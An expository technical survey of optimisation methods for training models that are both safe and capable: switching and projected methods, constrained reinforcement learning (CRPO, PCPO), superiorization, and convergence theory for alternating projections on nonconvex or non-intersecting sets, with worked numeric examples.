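Projected gradient descent takes a task step in every cycle, even if the model is unsafe. A switching method first checks the safety constraint, then takes a task step if the constraint holds and a safety step if it does not. *About some works of Boris Polyak on convergence of gradient methods* (2023) credits Polyak with the idea of switching and notes that such methods need little memory per iteration.

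Switching methods need a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The rule is to take a task step when $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le \tau + \varepsilon$ and a safety step otherwise. Suppose that both losses are convex, that no gradient is longer than $G$, and that the start is at distance $R$ from the best safe model $\theta^*$. Let the safety step be the linearised projection, and let the task step be

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert g_0 \rVert^2}\, g_0, \qquad g_0 = \nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta).$$

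*Comparing different subgradient methods for solving convex optimization problems with functional constraints* (2021) attributes a method with this task step to Nesterov. A safety step happens only when the violation exceeds $\varepsilon$, so it moves the parameters by at least $\varepsilon/G$ and reduces the squared distance to $\theta^*$ by at least $\varepsilon^2/G^2$. For a task step, expanding the square and using convexity gives

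$$\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \lVert \theta_k - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lVert g_0 \rVert^2}\big(L_{\text{task}}(\theta_k) - L_{\text{task}}(\theta^*)\big) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\lVert g_0 \rVert^2}.$$

As long as the task loss is more than $\varepsilon$ above the best safe value, this also reduces the squared distance by at least $\varepsilon^2/G^2$. The squared distance starts at $R^2$ and can't become negative, so within about $R^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, at least one iterate must exceed the safety threshold by at most $\varepsilon$ and have a task loss at most $\varepsilon$ above the best safe value. Without a tolerance, tiny violations would trigger tiny safety steps, and the argument would not guarantee a minimum reduction per step.

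The guarantee covers at least one iterate, which may not be the last. For example, suppose both goals in the one-parameter model use plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and no tolerance. Starting from 1, the parameter goes to 1.2, 1.08, 0.97, 1.17, 1.06 and 0.95, and keeps moving in and out of the safe set. Polyak's method returns the best iterate among those that pass the check, but noisy losses make that choice unreliable.

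Lan and Zhou (2016), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, adapted the method to gradients estimated from random samples. They return a weighted average of the iterates that passed. For convex losses, averaging cannot make the violation worse than the tolerance, but a deep network offers no such assurance. If $D$ measures the size of the region being searched, and $M_F$ and $M_G$ bound the task and safety gradients, their choice of step size and tolerance for $N$ steps is

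$$\gamma = \frac{D}{\sqrt{N}\,(M_F + M_G)}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{4D(M_F + M_G)}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

The expected excess task loss and the violation are then both at most $\varepsilon$. If $D(M_F + M_G)$ is 1, ten thousand steps guarantee an error of at most 0.04, and lowering that bound to 0.004 takes a million steps. When both functions are strongly convex, the number of steps needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints* (Basu and Nandy, 2019) extends the method to several constraints, closes gaps in the earlier proof and obtains the same $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate.

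These bounds become weaker when the trainer also has to estimate the safety loss. With $J$ random examples per check, Lan and Zhou's bound on the violation grows by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{J}$. Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) show in *Unified High-Probability Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Estimation* that if every estimate is within $\mathcal{E}$ of the true constraint value, their tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to include $\mathcal{E}$, and the final violation can be as large as $\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}$. A trainer that checks safety on a small batch therefore needs a stricter threshold than the intended limit.

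Luo and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed for accurate checks. Their method updates the previous estimate to account for the change in the parameters, so it doesn't need a large new batch at every step. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples falls from order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, which is about a hundred times fewer at an error of 0.01.

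### Switching and projecting in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximize reward. In safe reinforcement learning, actions also incur costs, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. These problems are nonconvex in the policy's parameters, so the proofs for convex problems do not apply directly.

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) proves that a switching method converges to the global optimum. The algorithm estimates the costs at each iteration. If every cost is within its limit plus a tolerance, it takes a step that increases the reward. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces one of the excessive costs. It returns a policy drawn at random from those that passed the check. For policies with separate parameters for each state, the expected reward gap and the expected violation after $T$ iterations are both of order $1/\sqrt{T}$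 from any starting point, provided the tolerance is of the same order.

The proof relies on natural policy gradient updates and on cost estimates so accurate that each step needs roughly $T$ inner iterations. For policies built from two-layer neural networks, the bound includes a further error of order $m^{-1/8}$, where $m$ is the network's width. Halving that term would require a network 256 times as wide. The result suggests that nonconvexity need not prevent convergence, but it gives little assurance that the error would be small in a practical network.

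Xu and colleagues also tested CRPO on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging a jointed arm. The comparison method used Lagrange multipliers, which are weights on the constraints that rise while a cost is too high and fall when it is not. CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits, while the comparison method alternated between enforcing the limits too strictly and too loosely, and earned less reward. CRPO can react at once because it has no weights that must decline first.

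PCPO, which Yang and colleagues introduced, is closer to projected gradient descent. It always takes a reward step, with a limit on how far the policy's behaviour can change, and then projects the result onto the constraint set. An earlier method, constrained policy optimization, tries to improve reward and satisfy the constraint in a single step, which can be impossible when the current policy violates the constraint. PCPO avoids that problem, but *CSPO* (2026) points out that it enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

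PCPO linearises the constraint at the policy before the reward step, which affects where training settles. In the one-parameter model, the half-space based on the earlier point $\theta_k$ is $\theta \le (\theta_k + 1/\theta_k)/2$. If the parameter stops changing from one cycle to the next, this condition becomes $\theta \le 1$, so there is no permanent violation. The same reasoning applies to any constraint, because the linear approximation is exact at the point where it was made. This method is less convenient to implement, because the trainer has to store the earlier parameters and the safety gradient at them.

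Yang and colleagues also bounded the damage from a single update. If the current policy satisfies the constraint, the next one exceeds the cost limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits the reward step, $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future costs, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected one-step cost advantage of the new policy over the old one in any state. Smaller steps give a tighter bound, as in the one-parameter model. But the numbers are not very useful. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the value in their experiments, and a discount of 0.99, the bound allows a violation of 140 times $\epsilon_C$.

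The measured results were much better than the bound. Across four simulated control tasks, PCPO averaged over 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. Violations were somewhat more common in two traffic-control tasks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to complex policy behaviour and a nonconvex constraint set. Projecting to the nearest parameters satisfied the constraints better than projecting to the policy with the most similar behaviour, but the latter gave steadier gains in reward. All the policies were small networks with two hidden layers, so the experiments are weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

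For deep networks, *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a switching method by Huang and Lin that allows weakly convex losses, which become convex when a large enough quadratic term is added. The benchmark version uses separate step sizes for the objective and the constraint, so the trainer can give corrections a larger step size than task updates.

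### Shrinking task steps

Superiorization starts from a method that already finds feasible points and inserts small steps that lower an objective. Censor (2022), in *Superiorization*, places it between feasibility-seeking and constrained minimisation. Satisfying the constraints is the main goal, and lowering the objective is secondary. For safety training, the basic method could be a sequence of projections onto several safe sets, with task steps inserted.

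If $A$ is one cycle of the basic method, the modified version is

$$\theta_{k+1} = A(\theta_k + \beta_k v_k), \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \beta_k < \infty ,$$

where $v_k$ is a direction of bounded length that lowers the task loss and $\beta_k$ is the step size. The basic method is called bounded perturbation resilient if such insertions can never prevent it from converging to a feasible point. Projection methods for convex sets with a common point have this property in finite dimensions, as Barshad, Censor and colleagues (2025), in *A necessary condition for the guarantee of the superiorization method*, recount. A projection never increases the distance to a feasible point, so only the insertions can increase it, and the total increase still to come shrinks to zero.

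The finite sum of the step lengths also limits how much the model can learn. In the one-parameter model, suppose the basic method is projection onto the safe set, the parameter starts at 0, and the task steps have lengths 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. These lengths add up to 0.5, so the parameter never gets past 0.5, where the task loss is 3.125. Projected gradient descent reaches 1, where the task loss is 2. Step lengths of $1/k$ also shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so a projected method that uses them can travel any distance.

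There is also no general proof that inserting task steps leaves the final model better at the task than the basic method alone would. In the earlier example with half-planes $y \le 0$ and $x + y \le 0$, alternating projections from $(1, 2)$ end at $(0.5, -0.5)$. If the task loss is $3x + 4y$ plus a constant, a task step of length 0.5 moves the start to $(0.7, 1.6)$, and the projections then end at $(0.35, -0.35)$. There $3x + 4y$ is −0.35, which is worse than the −0.5 reached without the task step. Later task steps can make up the difference, but steps of length 0.01, 0.005 and so on recover only 0.1 of the 0.15 in total.

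Barshad and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that covers a broad family of projection methods, provided that best feasible points exist and the objective is well behaved near them. Under this theorem, either the limit is a best feasible point, or the iterates eventually get strictly closer to the best feasible points in every cycle without necessarily reaching them. They also add a condition under which the method cannot beat its unmodified version unless it finds an optimum. Published experiments still repeatedly report lower objective values, mostly on large problems such as image reconstruction. To keep the task steps from shrinking too early, some implementations restart them at a larger size, which *GPU-accelerated superiorization on constrained physical problems with SupPy* (2026) describes as compatible with convergence to a feasible point.

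## What survives when the goals are not convex?

Convergence proofs for alternating projections and projected gradient descent rely on the fact that projecting onto a convex set never moves the parameters farther from any point in that set. This property fails for neural networks because neither their safe sets nor their capable sets are convex. The local theorems that still hold guarantee convergence only if training starts close enough to a model that is both safe and capable, and only if the two sets meet there in a suitable way.

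### Why the sets are not convex

With LoRA, the capable set can be convex only if the model was capable before any training. LoRA changes a weight matrix by a product $BA$, and flipping the signs of both factors leaves the product unchanged. If $(B, A)$ gives a capable model, so does $(-B, -A)$. A convex set containing both must also contain their midpoint $(0, 0)$, which is the original model.

The safe set is not convex either, for a similar reason. The pairs $(2B, A/2)$ and $(B/2, 2A)$ both have the product $BA$, but their midpoint, $(1.25B, 1.25A)$, has a product of about $1.56\,BA$. More uneven splits give midpoints whose product is any larger multiple of $BA$. A convex safe set that contained a change to the weights would therefore contain every enlargement of that change. The AsFT experiments by Yang and colleagues rule that out, since moving far enough in the direction of harmful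 fine-tuning made models unsafe.

When training can change all the weights, swapping two hidden units gives a network that computes the same function, but the midpoint between the original and swapped weights usually computes a different one. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) summarises earlier experiments which found that two trained networks usually have a path of low loss between them, but only occasionally a straight one.

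### How alternation gets stuck

Suppose a model with one parameter has the safety loss $\min\{\theta^2, (\theta-8)^2\}$ with $\tau = 1$, and the task loss $(\theta-5)^2$ with $\kappa = 9$. The safe set has two pieces, from −1 to 1 and from 7 to 9, and the capable set is the interval from 2 to 8. Every value from 7 to 8 is feasible. But a parameter that starts at 0 moves to 2, the nearest capable value, and then to 1, the nearest safe value. It then keeps alternating between 2 and 1, which looks to the trainer just like a problem with no solution.

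Alternating would have succeeded from any capable starting value above 4, because the nearest safe value would have been 7 or the starting value itself. But when the starting point is an aligned model, the process has to begin in the piece of the safe set that the model already occupies.

Linear regularity is enough for a linear rate when the sets are convex. In this nonconvex example, it holds with $\mu = 5$, but the method still fails. *About intrinsic transversality of pairs of sets* (Kruger, 2017) gives an example in the plane where linear regularity holds everywhere and the iterates still stop outside the intersection.

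Corrections that take less computation can add traps of their own. Noll (2021), in *Alternating projections with applications to Gerchberg-Saxton error reduction*, points out that a solver that searches for the nearest point by descending from the previous one may find only a local projection, the nearest point in its own neighbourhood. If the capable set ran from 5 to 8, an exact projection would take the parameter from 5 to 7, which is both safe and capable. A search that began at the last safe value, 0, would stop at 1, outside the capable set.

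Starting close to a solution doesn't guarantee convergence either. In *Transversality and alternating projections for nonconvex sets*, Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis (2016) take the right half of the horizontal axis as one set. The other consists of the origin and infinitely many parabolic arches that stand on the axis, each a third the size of its neighbour to the right. The sets meet at the origin and at the feet of the arches. The arch from 1 to 3 has its peak at $(2, 0.5)$. Projecting the peak onto the axis gives $(2, 0)$, and projecting that point back onto the arches gives the peak again, so the iterates alternate between these two points forever. The same happens at every smaller arch, so the method can fail from starting points arbitrarily close to the origin, even though linear regularity holds at the origin.

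### Sets that cross at an angle

Excluding such traps requires a condition on how the sets meet. A normal to a set at one of its points is a direction in which we can leave the set while that point remains the nearest one, at least at first. On a smooth surface, the normals are the perpendiculars. Write $N_{\mathcal{S}}(z)$ for the normals to the safe set at $z$, together with the limits of normals at nearby points. The sets satisfy transversality at a common point $z$ if no normal to one is exactly opposite to a normal to the other:

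$$N_{\mathcal{S}}(z) \cap -N_{\mathcal{C}}(z) = \{0\}.$$

Two lines that cross in the plane are transversal. A disc resting on a line is not transversal to it, because at the point of contact the disc has a normal pointing straight down and the line has one pointing straight up. Transversal sets still meet after a small shift, but lifting the disc slightly separates it from the line. *About subtransversality of collections of sets* gives the example of two copies of the same line, which no longer meet if one is shifted by any amount perpendicular to the line.

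If smooth losses define the sets and neither gradient is zero, the normals at a point on both boundaries are multiples of the two gradients. Transversality then fails only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the goals conflict, this happens at the most capable safe model, because no small change to that model can lower both losses. Transversality therefore fails when a trainer sets $\kappa$ to the lowest task loss of any safe model, whether or not the sets are convex.

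*Local convergence for alternating and averaged nonconvex projections* (Lewis, Luke and Malick, 2018, first published in 2009) gives the basic theorem that alternating projections converge linearly from any start close enough to a transversal common point, provided that one of the sets is also super-regular there. A super-regular set looks almost convex from close up. When a point is projected onto a convex set, the angle at the projection between the original point and any other point of the set is at least 90 degrees. For a super-regular set, the angle may be slightly smaller, as long as the shortfall vanishes near the common point. A safe set is super-regular at the common point if its loss has a continuous gradient that is not zero there. A disc with a wedge cut out is not super-regular at the inner corner.

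Drusvyatskiy and Lewis present the proof as an argument about one triangle. A safe point $z$ projects to a capable point $x$, which projects back to a safe point $z'$. Because the sets cross at an angle, the triangle's angle at $x$ is at least some $\alpha > 0$. If the safe set is super-regular, the angle at $z'$ is at least $90^\circ - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is as small as we like near the crossing. That leaves at most $90^\circ + \gamma - \alpha$ for the angle at $z$, and the sine rule gives

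$$\frac{\lVert z' - x \rVert}{\lVert z - x \rVert} \;\le\; \frac{\sin(90^\circ + \gamma - \alpha)}{\sin(90^\circ - \gamma)} = \frac{\cos(\alpha - \gamma)}{\cos\gamma} .$$

For small $\gamma$ the ratio is only slightly above $\cos\alpha$, so the moves shrink by at least a fixed factor per cycle. Their total length is therefore finite, so the iterates converge.

Lewis, Luke and Malick also quantify how close the start has to be. Suppose the angle conditions hold within a radius $r$ of a known common point, and the moves shrink by a factor $c$ per cycle. A start within $(1-c)r/4$ of that point is close enough, and the limit is at most $(1+c)/(1-c)$ times as far from the start as the known point is. With $c = 0.9$, a start within a fortieth of the radius is close enough, and the limit can be up to 19 times as far from the start as the known point is.

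Drusvyatskiy and colleagues later showed that transversality alone gives a linear rate, without super-regularity, though the guaranteed rate is slower. In the table, $\alpha$ is the smallest angle between a normal to one set and a reversed normal to the other. For two lines, this is the angle at which they cross. The theorems guarantee any factor slightly larger than the one shown.

| Assumption besides transversality | Factor per cycle | Cycles to cut the error a thousandfold, $\alpha = 60°$ | The same, $\alpha = 30°$ |
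|---|---|---|---|
| none | $\cos^2(\alpha/2)$ | 25 | 100 |
| one set is super-regular | $\cos\alpha$ | 10 | 49 |
| both sets are super-regular | $\cos^2\alpha$ | 5 | 25 |

Their proof uses only a weaker condition, intrinsic transversality, which requires that no segment joining the two sets near the common point be almost perpendicular to both. The arches violate this condition because the vertical segment under each peak is exactly perpendicular to both sets, so the iterates can alternate between its endpoints forever. Two lines that cross in three-dimensional space satisfy the weaker condition but not full transversality, since some direction is perpendicular to both lines.

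Drusvyatskiy and colleagues also studied semi-algebraic sets, which are sets defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. For two closed semi-algebraic sets, almost every shift of one makes them transversal wherever they meet. Merely touching is therefore exceptional, unless the trainer's choice of threshold produces it. Even without transversality, if one set is bounded and the method starts at a point in the other set close enough to the bounded one, the distance from the iterates to the feasible points shrinks to zero. The theorem does not guarantee that the iterates converge to a single feasible point. It also doesn't apply to the arches, because there are infinitely many of them.

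### Corrections that are only approximate

An exact projection reaches the set along a normal. Lewis and colleagues allowed one of the two projections to arrive at an angle $\varphi$ to the nearest normal, as long as it still reaches the set and no step is longer than the one before. In terms of angles, the factor in their bound changes from $\cos\alpha$ to $\cos(\alpha - \varphi)$, so the error has the same effect as reducing the crossing angle $\alpha$ by $\varphi$. The method can therefore tolerate errors of almost 60 degrees when the sets cross at 60 degrees, but only errors of less than 5 degrees when they cross at 5.

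The linearised projection usually doesn't land exactly on the set. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis proved that alternation still converges linearly from a nearby start if the projection's error shrinks faster than the distance to the set. The linearised projection meets this condition because its error shrinks with the square of that distance.

Two of the theorem's conditions matter for training. The safety loss must have a non-zero gradient at the boundary, so $\tau$ cannot be the lowest value the loss can reach. The projection onto the other set must also be exact, and each point near the crossing must have a unique nearest point in that set. The theorem therefore does not cover a trainer who linearises the safety correction and uses ordinary gradient steps for the task, even if everything else about the problem is favourable.

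### Iterates that never settle

Bauschke and Noll (2013), in *On cluster points of alternating projections*, constructed two sets in the plane for which the steps shrink to zero but the iterates never converge. They start with a spiral whose distance from the origin at angle $t$ is $1 + e^{-t}$, so it winds inward towards the unit circle. They place a sequence of points along the spiral, with each step half as long as the distance from the current point to the next turn. One set contains the even-numbered points and the other contains the odd-numbered points. Both sets also contain the whole unit circle, so every point on the circle is feasible.

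From any point on the spiral, the circle is about twice as far away as the next point, so the projection always goes to the next point. The iterates go around forever, coming arbitrarily close to every point on the circle without converging to any. Each turn takes about 535 times as many projections as the last, yet the total distance travelled is infinite.

This failure is milder than a trap under an arch, because the iterates approach the feasible points. A trainer who stopped once the steps were small would notice nothing wrong and would have a model that is nearly safe and nearly capable.

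The construction depends on very irregular sets. Bauschke and Noll proved that bounded iterates whose steps shrink to zero must converge if each set is a finite union of closed convex sets. Noll and Rondepierre (2013), in *On local convergence of the method of alternating projections*, traced the failure to the way the spiral's separate points crowd together near the circle. This crowding violates even a weak regularity condition, although successive steps on the spiral meet at a favourable angle.

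### The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property

For many losses, a property of the function itself rules out endless wandering. A differentiable function $f$ satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality near a stationary point $\theta^*$ if there are constants $m > 0$ and $0 \le q < 1$ such that, for every nearby $\theta$,

$$\lVert \nabla f(\theta) \rVert \;\ge\; m \, |f(\theta) - f(\theta^*)|^{q} .$$

The function $f$ can become flat only as its value approaches $f(\theta^*)$, and the exponent $q$ limits how quickly it flattens. The inequality was first known for analytic functions, which equal their power series near every point. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property extends it to many functions with kinks.

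Imagine the parameters sliding downhill towards the height $f^* = f(\theta^*)$ with velocity $-\nabla f$. The quantity $(f - f^*)^{1-q}$ then falls at the rate $(1-q)(f-f^*)^{-q}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. By the inequality, that is at least $(1-q)\,m\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert$, and $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ is the speed. If the parameters stay in the region where the inequality holds, the total distance they travel is at most

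$$\frac{(f(\theta_0) - f^*)^{1-q}}{(1-q)\,m} .$$

A path of finite length has an endpoint, so the parameters cannot circle forever.

For alternating projections, Noll and Rondepierre apply the inequality to half the squared distance to one set, evaluated only at points in the other set. If one of the sets also satisfies a mild regularity condition, the iterates converge from any nearby starting point. Convergence is linear for $q = 1/2$. For larger $q$, the error falls at least as fast as $k^{-(1-q)/(2q-1)}$ after $k$ cycles.

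For the disc resting on a line, the distance is about $x^2/2$. The function is then about $x^4/8$ and its slope is about $x^3/2$, so the slope is proportional to the $3/4$ power of the function.

| How the sets meet | The function grows like | $q$ | Error after $k$ cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| two lines crossing at an angle | $x^2$ | 1/2 | linear rate |
| a disc resting on a line | $x^4$ | 3/4 | $k^{-1/2}$ |
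| the curve $y = x^4$ resting on a line | $x^8$ | 7/8 | $k^{-1/6}$ |

The last two rates match the exact ones for convex sets, so the general bound loses nothing in these cases.

Noll and Rondepierre prove that their angle condition holds for all closed subanalytic sets, which include closed sets defined by finitely many analytic inequalities. A transformer built from matrix products, exponentials and smooth activation functions has an analytic loss, so its safe and capable sets belong to this class. (Huang and colleagues also assume the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property in their convergence proof for Lisa.) But the theorem does not give the value of $q$, and if $q$ is close to 1, the guaranteed rate is too slow to be useful.

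Nonconvex alternation has worked in practice without such proofs. The Gerchberg–Saxton method of 1972 reconstructs a signal from measurements that lack its phase. According to Noll, people used it successfully for more than 40 years before the first convergence proof appeared in 2013. He later used very irregular prior information about the signal to construct a case where the method fails to converge.

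### What this implies for large models

Large models often have far more parameters than their fine-tuning data has tokens. Suppose the safety data impose $m_1$ equations and the task data impose $m_2$ equations on the same $N$ parameters. If the gradients of all these equations are linearly independent at a common solution, the two solution sets are transversal there, and the common solutions near it form a surface with $N - m_1 - m_2$ dimensions. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples of 200 tokens each, one equation per token would remove only 2 million dimensions.

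This makes it plausible that the solution sets are large and intersect, but it doesn't prove that a common solution exists. If the task data contain answers to the same harmful requests that are paired with refusals in the safety data, extra parameters cannot make the model fit both. LoRA also leaves far fewer dimensions free.

Experiments with image classifiers partly support the optimistic view. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) compared networks trained on two tasks in sequence with networks trained on both together, starting from the same solution to the first task. Straight paths of low loss connected the jointly trained network to the sequentially trained one, both as it was after the first task and as it was after the second. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) infers that a joint solution lies inside the low-loss region around the first solution. It also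 found that rehearsal, which mixes stored examples from the first task into later training, keeps the network in that region. If the first task is alignment, there may be a safe and capable model that training can reach without leaving the safe set.

*Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model* (2022) found a less favourable pattern. The loss on the first task varied greatly along the straight line between successive solutions, both in ordinary sequential training and in one method that replayed old examples. It stayed nearly flat when the training enforced connectivity. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a joint solution can have good paths to both sequential solutions even if the direct line between those two is bad. But none of the studies measured the distance to the joint solution, which the local theorems depend on.

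Most of the evidence for language models concerns only the safe set. Peng and colleagues found wider safety basins in larger models. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with four methods and obtained basins of different sizes, so basin size also depends on how the model was trained.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.003$ to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, stayed at 0.9 or higher. The paper uses results of this kind to derive a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning. The bound depends on how far the weights move.

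However, random noise is a much easier test than a deliberate move. Noise of that size in about 7.6 billion weights moves the model a distance of roughly 260. If the weights instead move a distance $d$ in any chosen direction, the standard lower bound on a score between 0 and 1, averaged over the same noise, is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This bound falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.004. The first step of Adam, a common optimiser, moves the full set of weights by about 0.9 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, although the model may be much safer than the bound implies.

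Nobody appears to have verified the full set of hypotheses of any of these theorems for a language model.

| Hypothesis | Status for language models |
|---|---|
| a common point exists | plausible at moderate thresholds, unproven in general |
| the sets are subanalytic | true for smooth architectures |
| the sets are transversal | unmeasured |
| one set is super-regular | true where its loss has a non-zero gradient, but the radius is unmeasured |
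| training starts close enough | unmeasured |
| at least one projection is exact | false for ordinary training |

The crossing angle would be the easiest to estimate. For a model on the boundary of both sets, a trainer could compute the cosine between the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss. A cosine near −1 would mean that the sets barely cross, while a value of zero or above would be most favourable.

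The starting distance is harder to check, because it requires knowing a common point in advance. A trainer could instead begin with a task threshold so loose that the aligned model already meets it, then tighten it gradually. Lewis and colleagues proved a related result for two transversal sets, at least one of them super-regular. If one set shifts by a small vector $v$, alternating projections from the old common point converge to a new one at most $\lVert v \rVert(1+c)/(1-c)$ away. Tightening a threshold is not exactly a shift, but the result suggests that many small increases in the capability target are more likely to succeed than one large increase. As the target approaches the best that any safe model can achieve, $c$ approaches 1, and the increases have to become smaller.

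## What happens when no parameters satisfy both goals?

If a trainer keeps tightening the task threshold, the capable set and the safe set eventually no longer overlap. When both sets are convex, the parameters then usually settle into a cycle between them, and the final model depends on where in the cycle training stops. This cycle is easy to confuse with slow convergence, and for language models it is often unclear whether the goals conflict at all.

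### Two convex sets with a gap

Cheney and Goldstein solved the case of two closed convex sets in 1959. As Censor and Zaknoon recount, they proved that projecting a safe model onto the capable set and then back onto the safe set gives the same model if and only if no other safe model is closer to the capable set.

If a safe point $s$ projects to a capable point $c$, and $c$ projects back to $s$, then no safe point and capable point are closer together than $s$ and $c$. The proof uses two parallel planes perpendicular to the segment from $s$ to $c$, one through each end. Because both sets are convex, every capable point lies on the plane through $c$ or on the side away from $s$, and every safe point lies on the plane through $s$ or on the side away from $c$. The distance between the planes is the length of the segment, so any safe point and capable point are at least that far apart.

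Cheney and Goldstein also proved that repeated projections converge to such a pair if one set is compact (closed and bounded), or if one set is finite-dimensional and a nearest pair exists. A model has finitely many parameters, so the second condition holds whenever a nearest pair exists.

Sometimes the two sets have no nearest pair of points. Let the safe set be $\theta_2 \le 0$ and the capable set be the region where $\theta_1 > 0$ and $\theta_1\theta_2 \ge 1$. As $\theta_1$ grows, the capable set gets arbitrarily close to the safe set but never touches it. Starting from $(1, 0)$, alternating projections increase $\theta_1$ roughly as $(4k)^{1/4}$ after $k$ cycles, so after 10,000 cycles it is about 14 and each move is still about 0.07 long. *Infeasibility and Error Bound Imply Finite Convergence of Alternating Projections* (Behling, Bello-Cruz and Santos, 2020) restates the general result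 that the parameters grow without limit when there is no nearest pair. This could matter for language models because $-\log P$ reaches zero only when the probability $P$ is exactly 1, which usually requires infinitely large weights.

To illustrate the ordinary case, let the safe set be the disc of radius 1 centred at $(0,0)$ and the capable set the disc of radius 1 centred at $(3,0)$. Their nearest points are $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, so the gap between the sets is 1. Suppose training starts at $(0,1)$, on the edge of the safe set.

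| Cycle | After the task projection | Distance moved | After the safety projection | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.051, 0.316) | 2.162 | (0.988, 0.152) | 1.076 |
| 2 | (2.003, 0.076) | 1.017 | (0.999, 0.038) | 1.004 |
| 3 | (2.000, 0.019) | 1.001 | (1.000, 0.009) | 1.000 |

From then on, training alternates between 1 and 2 on the horizontal axis. If each loss is the squared distance to the centre of its disc, both thresholds are 1. A run that stops after a safety correction produces a model with a safety loss of 1 and a task loss of 4. If the run stops after a task phase, the two losses swap. Two teams with the same data and code could therefore report opposite results because their runs ended on different phases.

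Averaging the two checkpoints does not help. The midpoint, 1.5, has a loss of 2.25 on both goals and therefore fails both thresholds.

### Smaller steps hide the cycle

A trainer who sees the parameters jumping back and forth might reduce the step size. Suppose each update covers only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distance to the nearest point of the set it targets. On the horizontal axis of the disc example, the parameter then settles into alternating between $(3-\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ after each task update and $(3-2\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ after each safety correction.

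| $\varepsilon$ | After the task update | After the correction | Safety loss after the correction (limit 1) | Task loss after the correction (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| approaching 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

As the steps shrink, the run stops hopping between the two sets and converges to the midpoint, which minimises the sum of the squared distances to the sets but belongs to neither. With full-sized corrections, the run produced a safe model once per cycle.

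If only the task updates shrink and every correction remains a full projection, the parameter instead moves between 1 and $1 + \varepsilon$. The limit is the safe model nearest to the capable set, just as projected gradient descent converges to the best safe model when no safe model meets the task threshold.

### Three or more sets

Safety training can have several goals, such as refusing harmful requests and protecting private data, each with its own safe set. Gubin, Polyak and Raik showed that cyclic projections still settle into a cycle if the sets are closed and convex and at least one is bounded. They also showed, according to Censor and Zaknoon, that convergence is geometric if the sets have no common point and all of them, except possibly one, are strongly convex, as discs are.

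Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$. The task data require $x + y = 2$, the refusal data require $x = 0$ and the privacy data require $y = 0$. Starting at $(0,0)$, the task projection leads to $(1,1)$, the refusal projection to $(0,1)$ and the privacy projection back to $(0,0)$. If the privacy projection comes before the refusal projection, the intermediate point is $(1,0)$ instead of $(0,1)$. The two safety goals are compatible, since $(0,0)$ meets both, but a run that stops after the first safety correction violates the other safety goal.

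In 1983, Censor, Eggermont and Gordon proved that if each projection in a system of linear equations covers only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distance, the cycle shrinks to a single point as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. This point minimises the sum of the squared distances to the solution sets of the equations. In the example, each cycle ends with both parameters at $(1-\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$, which is 0 for full projections ($\varepsilon = 1$), 0.33 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 0.47 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The limit is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

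This compromise gives each correction equal weight, but the outcome depends on the schedule. If the trainer ran the privacy correction twice per cycle, the limit would move to about $(0.57, 0.29)$, which is closer to meeting the privacy goal and further from meeting the refusal goal.

In 2001 De Pierro conjectured that the same holds for convex sets in general. It holds for two sets, but *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture* (Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson, 2018) gives three bounded convex sets in three dimensions for which it fails. Two of the sets are vertical line segments of equal height. The third is part of a cylinder whose surface has infinitely many flat facets with alternating slopes. Every point on a certain vertical segment is an equally good least-squares compromise. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the cycle approaches this segment but keeps moving up and down its whole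 length. A trainer who lowered the step size over time could therefore see the parameters drift indefinitely among equally good compromises.

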